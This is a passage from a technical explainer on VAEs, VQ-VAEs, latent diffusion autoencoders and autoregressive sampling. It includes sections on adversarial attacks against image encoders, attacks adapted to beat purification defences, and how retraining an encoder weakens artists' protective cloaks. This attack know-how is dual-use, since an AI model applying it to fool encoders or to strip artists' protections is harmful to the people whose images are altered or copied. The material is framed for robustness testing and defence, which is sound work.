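The code has the same distribution as before, but it is now ordinary arithmetic on the encoder's outputs. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 changes $z$ by $0.01\epsilon$, so gradients can pass from the decoder back into the encoder. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of images. Kingma and Welling used 100.
2. Run each image through the encoder to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
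3. Draw $\epsilon$ and compute $z$. One draw per image is enough with a batch of this size.
4. Run $z$ through the decoder and compute the reconstruction term.
5. Compute the KL term from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the formula, which needs no sampling.
6. Move the weights of both networks one gradient step up the bound.

To generate a new image, the user draws $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder once. This step does not need the encoder. The decoder outputs a distribution over images, but most developers show its mean without adding noise.

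### The decoder and the KL weight

For black-and-white pixels, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white. For colour images, the textbook choice is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$ around the decoder's output $f(z)$. The reconstruction term is then a scaled squared error, $-\|x - f(z)\|^2/2s^2$, plus a constant.

Many developers also multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the codes closer to the prior, and a smaller one lets them carry more information. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that doubling $\beta$ moves the optimum in the same way as doubling $s^2$, so the two are effectively one setting. It is easy to change this setting by accident, for example by averaging the squared error over a 784-pixel image instead of summing it, which multiplies the effective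 KL weight by 784.

In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) measured the effect of $\beta$ on handwritten digits with 30-number codes. The model used 18 code dimensions at $\beta = 0.5$, 14 at $\beta = 1$ and 11 at $\beta = 2$. It used the most dimensions at $\beta = 0.5$ but had its worst test score there, a negative ELBO of 102.9 nats compared with 97.2 at $\beta = 1$.

### Blurred outputs

Li and colleagues show that the best output of a Gaussian decoder for a given code is the weighted average of all the training images that could have received that code. This explains the blur. Suppose the code doesn't determine which side of an edge a pixel lies on, so the pixel is black (0) half the time and white (1) otherwise. Predicting grey (0.5) gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while predicting black or white gives 0.5, so the decoder minimizes its error by making the edge grey.

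Blur appears in reconstructions as well as in new samples, so a tester can find it by comparing originals with their reconstructions. Developers usually reduce it by adding two losses. A *perceptual loss* compares images by their features in a pretrained recognition network instead of pixel by pixel. An adversarial loss, as in a GAN, penalises grey edges because a discriminator easily learns to detect them. Some of the resulting sharp detail is invented, so it may differ from the original even though it looks plausible.

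### Posterior collapse

In *posterior collapse*, the encoder gives every image the same code distribution, the prior. The KL term is then zero, the code carries no information about the image, and the decoder's output doesn't depend on it. Often only some of the code's dimensions collapse.

Demisse describes how a dimension collapses. The KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1 with a force of $1/\sigma - \sigma$, which is 1.5 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The reconstruction term pushes back only to the extent that the decoder uses that dimension. As $\sigma$ grows, the dimension gets noisier, so the decoder uses it less and the reconstruction term pushes back less. In Demisse's tests on digits, a standard VAE lost 16 of its 30 dimensions this way. Some of that loss is harmless, because the corners of digit images are always blank and 30 dimensions may be more than necessary.

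A powerful decoder makes collapse worse. During training, the autoregressive decoder PixelCNN receives the real pixels that precede the one it is predicting, so it can predict well without the code. On CIFAR-10, Demisse's standard VAE lost 173 of 512 dimensions with an ordinary decoder and 378 with PixelCNN. Its likelihood bound on the test set nevertheless improved from 4.65 to 3.52 bits per colour value (lower is better), so the bound alone would not have revealed the additional collapse.

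The better check is to compute the KL term separately for each dimension and count the dimensions whose $\mu$ varies between images. Demisse uses a variance of 0.01 as the cut-off. Song, Kim and Lee (2025) note in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* that collapse also shows in the outputs, as reconstructions lose the details of the particular input and generated samples become less diverse.

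Li and colleagues calculated that the whole code collapses when $\beta s^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data varies most. They predicted thresholds of 23.78 for tiny greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images and 22.15 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and the KL term fell to zero at about those values. The rule gives a useful upper limit on the weight, but individual dimensions can collapse at much lower weights.

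Demisse's fix, λ-VAE, passes less noise to the decoder, $\sigma^\lambda\epsilon$ with $\lambda > 1$, but computes the KL term from the original $\sigma$. It cut the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on digits and from 378 to none with PixelCNN. Because the KL term no longer matches the distribution the codes are sampled from, the objective isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the likelihood. The dimension counts are therefore better evidence for the method than its reported likelihood gains.

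### Regions the decoder never learned

The decoder trains only on codes that the encoder produces, while generation draws codes from the prior. Suppose the encoder maps each image to a single number, close to −2 for cats and close to +2 for dogs. About 68% of draws from a standard Gaussian fall between −1 and 1, where the decoder never had a training example and could output anything. Reconstructions would look excellent even though most new samples would be malformed, so a tester has to decode draws from the prior to see the fault.

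In Demisse's results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the most aggressive setting of λ-VAE gave the sharpest reconstructions, but its samples from the prior scored worse than those from a milder setting (−2,167 versus −1,776).

Raising the KL weight fills the gaps, but at a price. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

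Here $I(x;z)$ is the information the code carries about the image, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of all the encoder's codes pooled. Only the mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior causes gaps, but a heavier penalty can also make the encoder discard information, which leads towards collapse. The alternative is to train a second generative model to produce the codes, without pushing $q(z)$ closer to the prior. Most current image generators that contain an autoencoder work this way.

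### Quantised codes

A VQ-VAE (vector-quantised VAE) replaces the Gaussian code with entries from a learned list of vectors, the *codebook*. *VQ-VAE* comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors $z_e$, and a quantiser swaps each one for the nearest codebook vector $e$ before decoding. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful slope, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this *straight-through* gradient is biased but effective. The loss has three parts:

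$$-\log p(x \mid e) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e\|^2 + \gamma\,\|z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|^2$$

The symbol sg marks a value that training treats as a constant. The middle term moves codebook vectors towards the encoder's outputs, and the last term, the *commitment loss*, keeps those outputs close to the codebook vectors chosen for them.

The encoder picks one codebook entry deterministically at each grid position. *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation* (2018) explains that, with a uniform prior over the entries, the KL term is then constant. For a codebook of 1,024 entries, it is $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$ nats, or 10 bits, per grid position. Training cannot reduce this term by making the code carry less information about the image, so the usual pressure towards posterior collapse disappears. However, the loss updates only the entries that the quantiser selects, so the others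 may stay unused permanently. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024) proposes a linear layer as the remedy.

Drawing each grid position independently from the uniform prior would give a jumbled image, because neighbouring patches wouldn't match. Developers therefore write the grid as a sequence of integers and train an autoregressive model to predict them one by one. The quantised autoencoder serves as the model's *tokeniser*. A 32-by-32 grid, the size the VQ-VAE paper used for ImageNet, becomes 1,024 tokens. VQ-GAN keeps this arrangement and adds perceptual and adversarial losses, so the decoder can fill in sharp texture from a coarser grid, which has fewer tokens and is faster to generate.

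### The compressor inside latent diffusion

Latent diffusion normally uses continuous codes. According to *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, shrinks a 256-by-256 image to a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The developer trains the VAE first, freezes it, then trains the diffusion model on its codes. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) lists the standard parts of the VAE's loss: pixel reconstruction, a perceptual loss, an adversarial loss and a penalty that regularises the code distribution.

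The diffusion model can't restore what the VAE discards. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists smoothed textures and colour distortions as typical results. It also reports that decoding one 1024-by-1024 image took 92 milliseconds on an H800, a data-centre chip. The autoencoder also matters to an assessor, because someone who uploads a picture for editing controls the encoder's input, and reconstruction error can be a clue to whether an image was in the training data.

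### Replacing the encoder

Zheng and colleagues replaced the VAE's encoder with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels to recognise images, and trained only a decoder. They call the result a *representation autoencoder*. Its codes capture an image's content far better than a VAE's do. A linear classifier using them identified the correct ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with about 8% using codes from Stable Diffusion's VAE.

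A standard diffusion model did badly on these codes, with an FID of 23.08 compared with 7.13 on the VAE's codes. Each position now held 768 numbers instead of four, and Zheng and colleagues proved that a diffusion network narrower than that cannot fit them. Adding more noise during training, to suit the larger codes, lowered the FID to 4.81. The decoder had also been trained only on exact encoder outputs, so it had not learned to decode the diffusion model's slightly imperfect codes. Training it on noisy codes lowered the FID to 4.28 but made reconstruction slightly worse. A wider output stage and longer training lowered the FID to 1.51.

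Zheng and colleagues' reconstructions have a better FID than the VAE's (0.49 against 0.62, where lower is better), but *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports that this kind of encoder often visibly degrades reconstructions, because recognition networks discard low-level detail. Both findings can hold, since FID compares whole sets of images rather than each reconstruction with its original. When a system edits users' photographs, a tester should therefore measure the error image by image.

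Later work deals with other weaknesses. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, combine several of the encoder's layers instead of using only the last. They also address the original's trouble with guidance, an extra push towards the prompt or label during denoising. The original method had required training a second, weaker diffusion model for this. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) merges neighbouring code positions so that the diffusion model has fewer to process. *RAE-AR* (2026) reports that researchers had rarely tried such codes in autoregressive image models.

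### Training both parts together, or dropping the autoencoder

A frozen VAE's codes never adapt to the diffusion model. Training the two together lets the codes adapt, but the encoder can then lower the diffusion loss by making all codes nearly alike, and therefore easy to predict. When Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SpeeDiff*, the diffusion model's error on the codes was almost zero, but the decoded images were still wrong. They fixed this by decoding the diffusion model's estimate of the clean code and comparing the result with the original pixels, so that uninformative codes raise the loss.

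The table gives their FID on 256-by-256 ImageNet images after 80 passes through the data. Each row adds one change to the row above. Training the two parts separately gave an FID of 13.02.

| Joint training | Diffusion loss kept out of the encoder | Diffusion loss also trains the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| With the pixel comparison | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| With newer network designs | 7.52 | 3.66 |
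| With codes aligned to a pretrained encoder | 3.47 | 1.69 |

Letting the diffusion loss reach the encoder clearly helps when the pixel comparison is included, but hurts when it is left out. With longer training, the full system reached 1.50, and the version without the pretrained encoder reached 2.42.

Other developers remove the autoencoder. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a revival of diffusion on raw pixels, despite the computation it requires. Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba compared latent and pixel diffusion using the same network, data and amount of computation, with more than 20 billion image–text pairs. The latent model learned faster and stayed ahead throughout. They therefore trained the model in latent space first, then switched it to pixels. The finished models, which also process larger image patches, matched their latent counterparts overall and ran 3.18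 to 4.75 times faster.

The switch doesn't remove all of the VAE's influence. Jiang and colleagues' pixel model learned fastest from images that the latent model had generated, but it inherited faults such as malformed lettering. Mixing high-quality real photographs into the training data corrected these faults.

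## Testing an encoder against small changes to its input

An encoder is open to attack if an attacker can choose the image it receives. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagined a sender and a receiver who share a VAE and save bandwidth by transmitting only codes. An attacker shows the sender a picture of a kitten with slightly altered pixels. The sender encodes it and transmits the code, but the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a picture of a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The same weakness affects services that encode users' photographs for editing.

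### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original image, $x_t$ the image the attacker wants the decoder to return, and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, write the attack as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q_\phi(z \mid x_t)\big)$$

The size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and $c$ is the largest size allowed. The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but to adjust the pixels rather than the weights. This requires white-box access to the encoder. An attacker with no particular target can instead maximise how far the code or the reconstruction moves. Backdoored autoencoders and poisoning tools such as Nightshade work through training instead.

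The first demonstrations came from Kos and colleagues and, at about the same time, from Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. Tabacof and colleagues first tried to match the decoder's output to the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Matching the input's code to the target's code worked, although autoencoders were much harder to fool than classifiers. The reconstruction moved closer to the target roughly in proportion to how much they changed the input. Kos and colleagues also had more success aiming at the code, which turned about 85 of 100 reconstructions of house-number pictures into convincing zeros, compared with about 5 when they aimed at the output.

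Attacking a VAE's output can work better than attacking its code. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) measures resistance on a scale where 100 means that the attack made no progress. DRAW, a VAE that builds up an image in 16 steps, scored 95 against attacks on its code but only 47 against attacks on its output. A simple VAE scored 25 and 27 respectively. Testing DRAW only with attacks on its code would have made it look almost immune.

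### How far a small change can move the code

The encoder's Jacobian $J$ gives how fast each number in the code's mean $\mu$ changes with each pixel value. A small change $\delta$ to the input moves $\mu$ by about $J\delta$. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches changes in different directions, and no change is stretched by more than the largest one.

Suppose the largest singular value is 40. A change of size 0.05 in the worst direction then moves the code by $40 \times 0.05 = 2$. If the encoder gives this image's code a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 20 standard deviations. During training, the decoder almost never received a code that far out for this image. The decoder will produce a different image, or a malformed one if the code falls in a gap between the training images' codes.

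Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, showed how to find the worst direction without a long search. It is the top eigenvector of

$$G = J_\mu^{T}J_\mu + J_\sigma^{T}J_\sigma$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ hold the slopes of the code's mean and standard deviation. If the standard deviation hardly varies, the top eigenvalue is the square of the largest singular value, or 1,600 in the example. On digits, clothing and faces, a single step in this direction left the input looking much the same but clearly changed the reconstruction. The top eigenvalue also gives auditors a vulnerability score for each image.

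### Why ordinary changes do little

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the opposite claim, that VAE encoders shrink small changes to an image. Both descriptions can be true, because an ordinary change rarely points in the direction that affects the encoder's output most.

Take an image of 196,608 numbers and a code of 4,096, the sizes in Stable Diffusion's VAE. Suppose that one singular value is 40 and the other 4,095 are 1. A random change spreads its size evenly over all 196,608 input directions, and the encoder ignores most of them. On average, a random change of size 0.05 moves the code by about

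$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{40^2 + 4{,}095}{196{,}608}} \approx 0.0085$$

The encoder shrinks the random change to about a sixth of its size, but it stretches the worst change of the same original size fortyfold. In practice, Kos and colleagues found that random noise as large as their attacks did not significantly change the reconstructions of digits, though the attacks did. Testing an encoder with random noise therefore reveals little about how it will respond to an attack.

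Attackers can also make a larger total change to a large image. Many tests limit the change to each pixel value, often to 8 steps out of 255. Across 196,608 values, changes of that size give a $\|\delta\|$ of almost 14, so an attack can succeed even if the largest singular value is far below 40.

### Training a less sensitive encoder

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, derived a safe margin $R$. For any change smaller than $R$, the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a chosen distance of the original one. For small changes,

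$$R \ge \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction stays within the chosen distance without an attack. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts $p$ to a number of standard deviations (97.7% gives 2), and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squares of the singular values. In the example above, $\|J\|_F$ is about 75, so the formula guarantees a margin of only $0.1 \times 2/75 \approx 0.003$.

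According to the formula, a wider spread of codes and smaller slopes should both make a VAE more resistant. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ achieves both, and Camuto and colleagues found that it did make VAEs more resistant. It also blurs reconstructions, and too large a weight makes them useless even without an attack. Penalising the Jacobian directly made the model worse at generating images.

Other methods are meant to avoid the blur. Khan and Storkey blended pairs of training images and trained the encoder to give each blend the corresponding blend of the two images' codes. This fills some of the gaps between codes, and lowered the top eigenvalue on digits and clothing. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) penalises statistical dependence between the code's dimensions. It applies the penalty to the top layer of a VAE with several layers of codes, a design that reconstructs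 images more accurately. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports that adding noise to the training data helps control the encoder's slope.

Barrett and colleagues offer a guarantee instead of a measured improvement. They build the VAE so that the decoder's slope never exceeds $a$ and the encoder's never exceeds $b$, and fix the code's standard deviations $\sigma$. With probability above $\epsilon$, the reconstruction then moves by no more than $r$ for any change smaller than

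$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)(r/a)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}}{b}$$

With $a = 2$, $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, $r = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the safe size is 0.34 when $b = 2$ and 0.017 when $b = 40$. The guarantee holds for every input and every attack.

For a large pretrained encoder, the more practical option is *adversarial training*, which means training on attacked inputs (it does not involve a GAN's discriminator). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied it to Stable Diffusion's VAE and called the result SRL-VAE. They froze the decoder and trained the encoder for 5,000 steps on 100,000 images. Each step had two parts:

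1. Search for the change, of at most 8/255 per pixel value, that most damages the reconstruction.
2. Update the encoder so that the altered image decodes to the original, with a penalty for moving the codes of unaltered images.

The penalty lets existing diffusion models keep working with the new encoder. On ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, the FID of the reconstructions improved from 8.79 to 7.92, although a perceptual error measure worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the penalty, the FID worsened to 15.46. A lighter penalty gave more resistance to attack, so a developer has to balance robustness against compatibility.

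### When a failed attack proves little

A defender can also correct the code after encoding, without changing the VAE. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) start from the encoder's code and take partly random steps towards codes that better explain the image. A small change to the image barely alters which codes explain it well, so the steps tend to lead back towards the unaltered image's code. This made several kinds of VAE more robust, but Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the correction step.

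Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, tested this defence against an attacker who takes it into account. They also found that attack tests more generally can make an autoencoder look robust when it isn't. An attack computes its pixel changes from gradients that pass back through every layer of the network. Layers with singular values near zero can shrink those gradients; three layers that each multiply a gradient by 0.01 leave a millionth of it. The search then stalls, even though a damaging change exists.

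Their attack, GRILL, maximises a product:

$$\Delta_{\text{out}} \cdot \sum_k \Delta_k$$

The first factor, $\Delta_{\text{out}}$, is the change in the reconstruction, and $\Delta_k$ is the change in the values at layer $k$. When the gradient of $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ vanishes, layers nearer the input still provide a gradient, weighted by the change in the reconstruction so far.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues looked for a single change that would damage the reconstructions of many images. On NVAE, a VAE with many layers of codes and many near-zero singular values, GRILL caused 38% to 57% more distortion than existing attacks. On a plain VAE with a weighted KL term, which had few such values, GRILL did about as well as the best existing attack. With the correction step, GRILL's advantage grew to as much as 102% on NVAE and 78% on the plain VAE. The correction still reduced the total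 damage, but it was less effective than tests with the existing attacks had suggested.

*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) similarly warns that, in neural image compression, defences that clean up the input can weaken once attackers adapt to them. An auditor should therefore attack the complete system, including its defences, and check that the gradients have not vanished. GRILL does not extend directly to VQ-VAEs, whose codes are discrete.

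### Image cloaks

Artists and photographers can use the same weakness to protect their work by adding a small change, called a *cloak*, to a picture before publishing it. When someone feeds the picture to a latent diffusion model, the encoder produces a misleading code, so the model edits or learns from something other than what a person sees. PhotoGuard aims to stop unwanted editing, while Glaze and the similar tool Mist aim to stop models from copying an artist's style.

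Lee and colleagues tested how well these cloaks work against their retrained encoder. They edited 100 pictures with and without each cloak, then compared the results. A working cloak makes the results differ, which gives a high FID and a low similarity score from CLIP, a network that compares the content of images.

| Cloak | FID, original encoder | FID, retrained encoder | CLIP similarity, original encoder | CLIP similarity, retrained encoder |
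|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

An FID based on 100 pictures is imprecise, but every cloak lost much of its effect on both measures. Training that protects an editing service from malicious uploads therefore also removes much of the protection artists get from cloaks. Lee and colleagues weakened all the cloaks by retraining the encoder once, which took few resources.

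Studies up to 2026 have generally found that cloaks offer temporary protection. A cloak can work well against the encoder it was designed for, but it becomes less effective when someone cleans the picture first or uses a different encoder. Cleaning every picture in a large dataset is expensive, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a cloak may still deter copying on a large scale. But a copier can download pictures and wait for a better cleaning method or a new model, and the artist can't update the downloaded copies. A cloak made for Stable Diffusion's VAE may also have little effect on newer image generators that use a different kind of encoder or work directly on pixels.

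## Training an autoregressive model and sampling from it

Unlike a GAN or a VAE, an autoregressive model is trained by directly increasing the exact probability it assigns to its training examples. The harder choices come during generation, when the developer must decide how to select each token and the model must continue from the tokens it has already generated.

### The chain rule and the loss

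The chain rule splits the probability of a sequence into one factor per token:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The rule holds for any distribution and any order of the tokens, so the split is exact. Given the tokens so far, called the *prefix*, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It gives each token $i$ a score $u_i$, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$.

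The *cross-entropy loss* for one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the whole text is their product, 0.01. The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, which add up to 4.6, or 1.54 per token.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss, here $e^{1.54} \approx 4.6$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. The total loss is also about 4.6, but this is a coincidence. A text twice as long with the same average loss would have a total loss of 9.2 and the same perplexity. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

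The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is that token's predicted probability minus 1. Gradient descent therefore pushes this logit up most where the model gave the correct token the lowest probability. In the example, the slope is −0.9 for the third token and −0.5 for the first.

Training uses *teacher forcing*, which means the prefix always comes from the real text, even where the model would have predicted something else. This makes training fast because the whole text is known in advance, so the network can process every position in one pass, using a mask to hide later tokens from each position.

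### Rules for picking a token

To generate text, the program runs the network on the prompt, picks a token, appends it and repeats. *Greedy* decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random according to the network's probabilities, usually after adjusting them.

*Temperature* divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 67% to 87%:

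| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Other rules discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k = 2$ and a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example become 73% and 27%. *Nucleus sampling*, or *top-p*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed it because no fixed $k$ suits every position. Hundreds of words may be reasonable after "the", but very few are after "the United States of".

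### Repetition and incoherence

Holtzman and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured the perplexity of each set of passages under the same model.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
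|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling with no adjustment | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k of 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding produces text that is far more predictable than human text and usually ends up repeating itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

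Sampling with no adjustment rarely loops, but the text becomes incoherent. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and the model's estimates for them are unreliable. If together they hold only 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of including at least one. The model must then continue from a word that makes little sense.

Newer models are less sensitive to these choices at ordinary settings. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reports that default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and tests 13 open-weight models on questions with checkable answers. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six models' text ran on until it hit the length limit or never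 reached an answer, but they rarely gave more wrong answers. Discarding unlikely tokens recovered most of the loss, but it brought no clear gain at 0.7 or 1.0 on models that had kept their accuracy. With only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not rule out gains of up to 9 points.

A weakness of top-p is that it keeps more unlikely tokens as the temperature rises. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two tokens at a temperature of 1, because together they hold 91% of the probability. At a temperature of 2 they hold only 81%, so it keeps the third as well. The increase is much larger with a full vocabulary. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that the median number of tokens a top-p of 0.9 kept rose from 2 at a temperature of 1 to about 90,000 at a temperature of 2.

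They also ran coding agents built on three Qwen3.5 models on 100 software issues. At a temperature of 2, the agents resolved none with top-p. They resolved 46 to 62 with *top-nσ*, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Top-k does too, but agents using it also failed at a temperature of 2, because it keeps 50 tokens even where only one makes sense.

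The order in which a program applies the temperature and discards tokens also matters. Several popular programs for running language models apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp discards tokens first by default. When tokens are discarded first, the temperature can't enlarge the set that remains, and Roush and colleagues found that this order prevented the collapse for several rules. A test report should therefore state the temperature, the rule and the order in which the program applied them.

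### Errors that compound

With teacher forcing, every prefix in training is real text, but in use the prefix contains the model's own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that teacher forcing in effect teaches a model that all the preceding steps are correct.

If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that $t$ steps all succeed is $p^t$. At 99% per step, this chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. The formula assumes $p$ stays constant, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). In each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a dictionary supplied with the prompt and added it to a running total. To separate the effect of mistakes from that of length, they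 rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not histories full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a plausible continuation, and because the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

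A single mistake can also persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model number the records in a long list, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's history by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs when every later message stated that count. For a long task, a developer can therefore store important values outside the model and repeat them in each message.

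Every mistake in these tasks carries forward, which may not be true of ordinary writing. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If each token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% chance of error, the whole text has a 0.004% chance of being correct. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others are almost error-free, the chance is 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their argument from other studies and did not measure the two error rates together, but the argument helps explain why long texts often stay coherent.

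Exposure bias may matter more outside text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) measured a considerable drop in audio quality when the model continued from its own tokens. For images, *RAE-AR* reports that codes with many numbers per position make the problem worse. To counter this, it adds noise to the tokens in training prefixes so that the model learns to continue from imperfect ones.

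### Turning an image into a sequence

An image model needs tokens and an order in which to predict them. A quantised autoencoder usually supplies the tokens, as a grid of integers, and the standard order is *raster order*, row by row from the top left.

Raster order suits images poorly. In a 16-by-16 grid, a token and the one directly below it are 16 places apart in the sequence. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model also cannot fill in the top of a picture given the bottom. Three newer designs address these problems.

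**VAR** (visual autoregressive modeling), the design of Tian and colleagues, predicts the next scale instead of the next token. Its tokeniser describes an image with a series of grids, from a single token up to 16 by 16. Each grid records what the coarser ones left out, and the decoder adds them together. The network predicts all the tokens of one grid at once, given the coarser grids:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

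Here $r_k$ is the whole grid at scale $k$. The later grids add local detail, such as facial features, according to *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026). Generating an image takes about 10 steps instead of 256.

Tokens drawn in the same step cannot depend on each other, so predicting them together can produce combinations that don't occur in the data. Suppose the next two words are "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that draws both words at once produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Even if its probabilities for each word are perfect, its distribution diverges from the data by at least 0.69 nats. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) blame this effect for the lower accuracy of language models that fill in several tokens in parallel. The effect should be smaller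 in VAR, because the coarser grids have already determined the overall layout.

**RAR** (randomized autoregressive modeling) still predicts one token at a time and changes only the training. In *Randomized Autoregressive Visual Generation*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) first shuffle the tokens of every training image, so the network learns to predict each patch from neighbours on any side. They then reduce the share of shuffled images to zero, and the finished model generates in raster order. A shuffled prefix doesn't show which position comes next, so RAR adds that position to the network's input.

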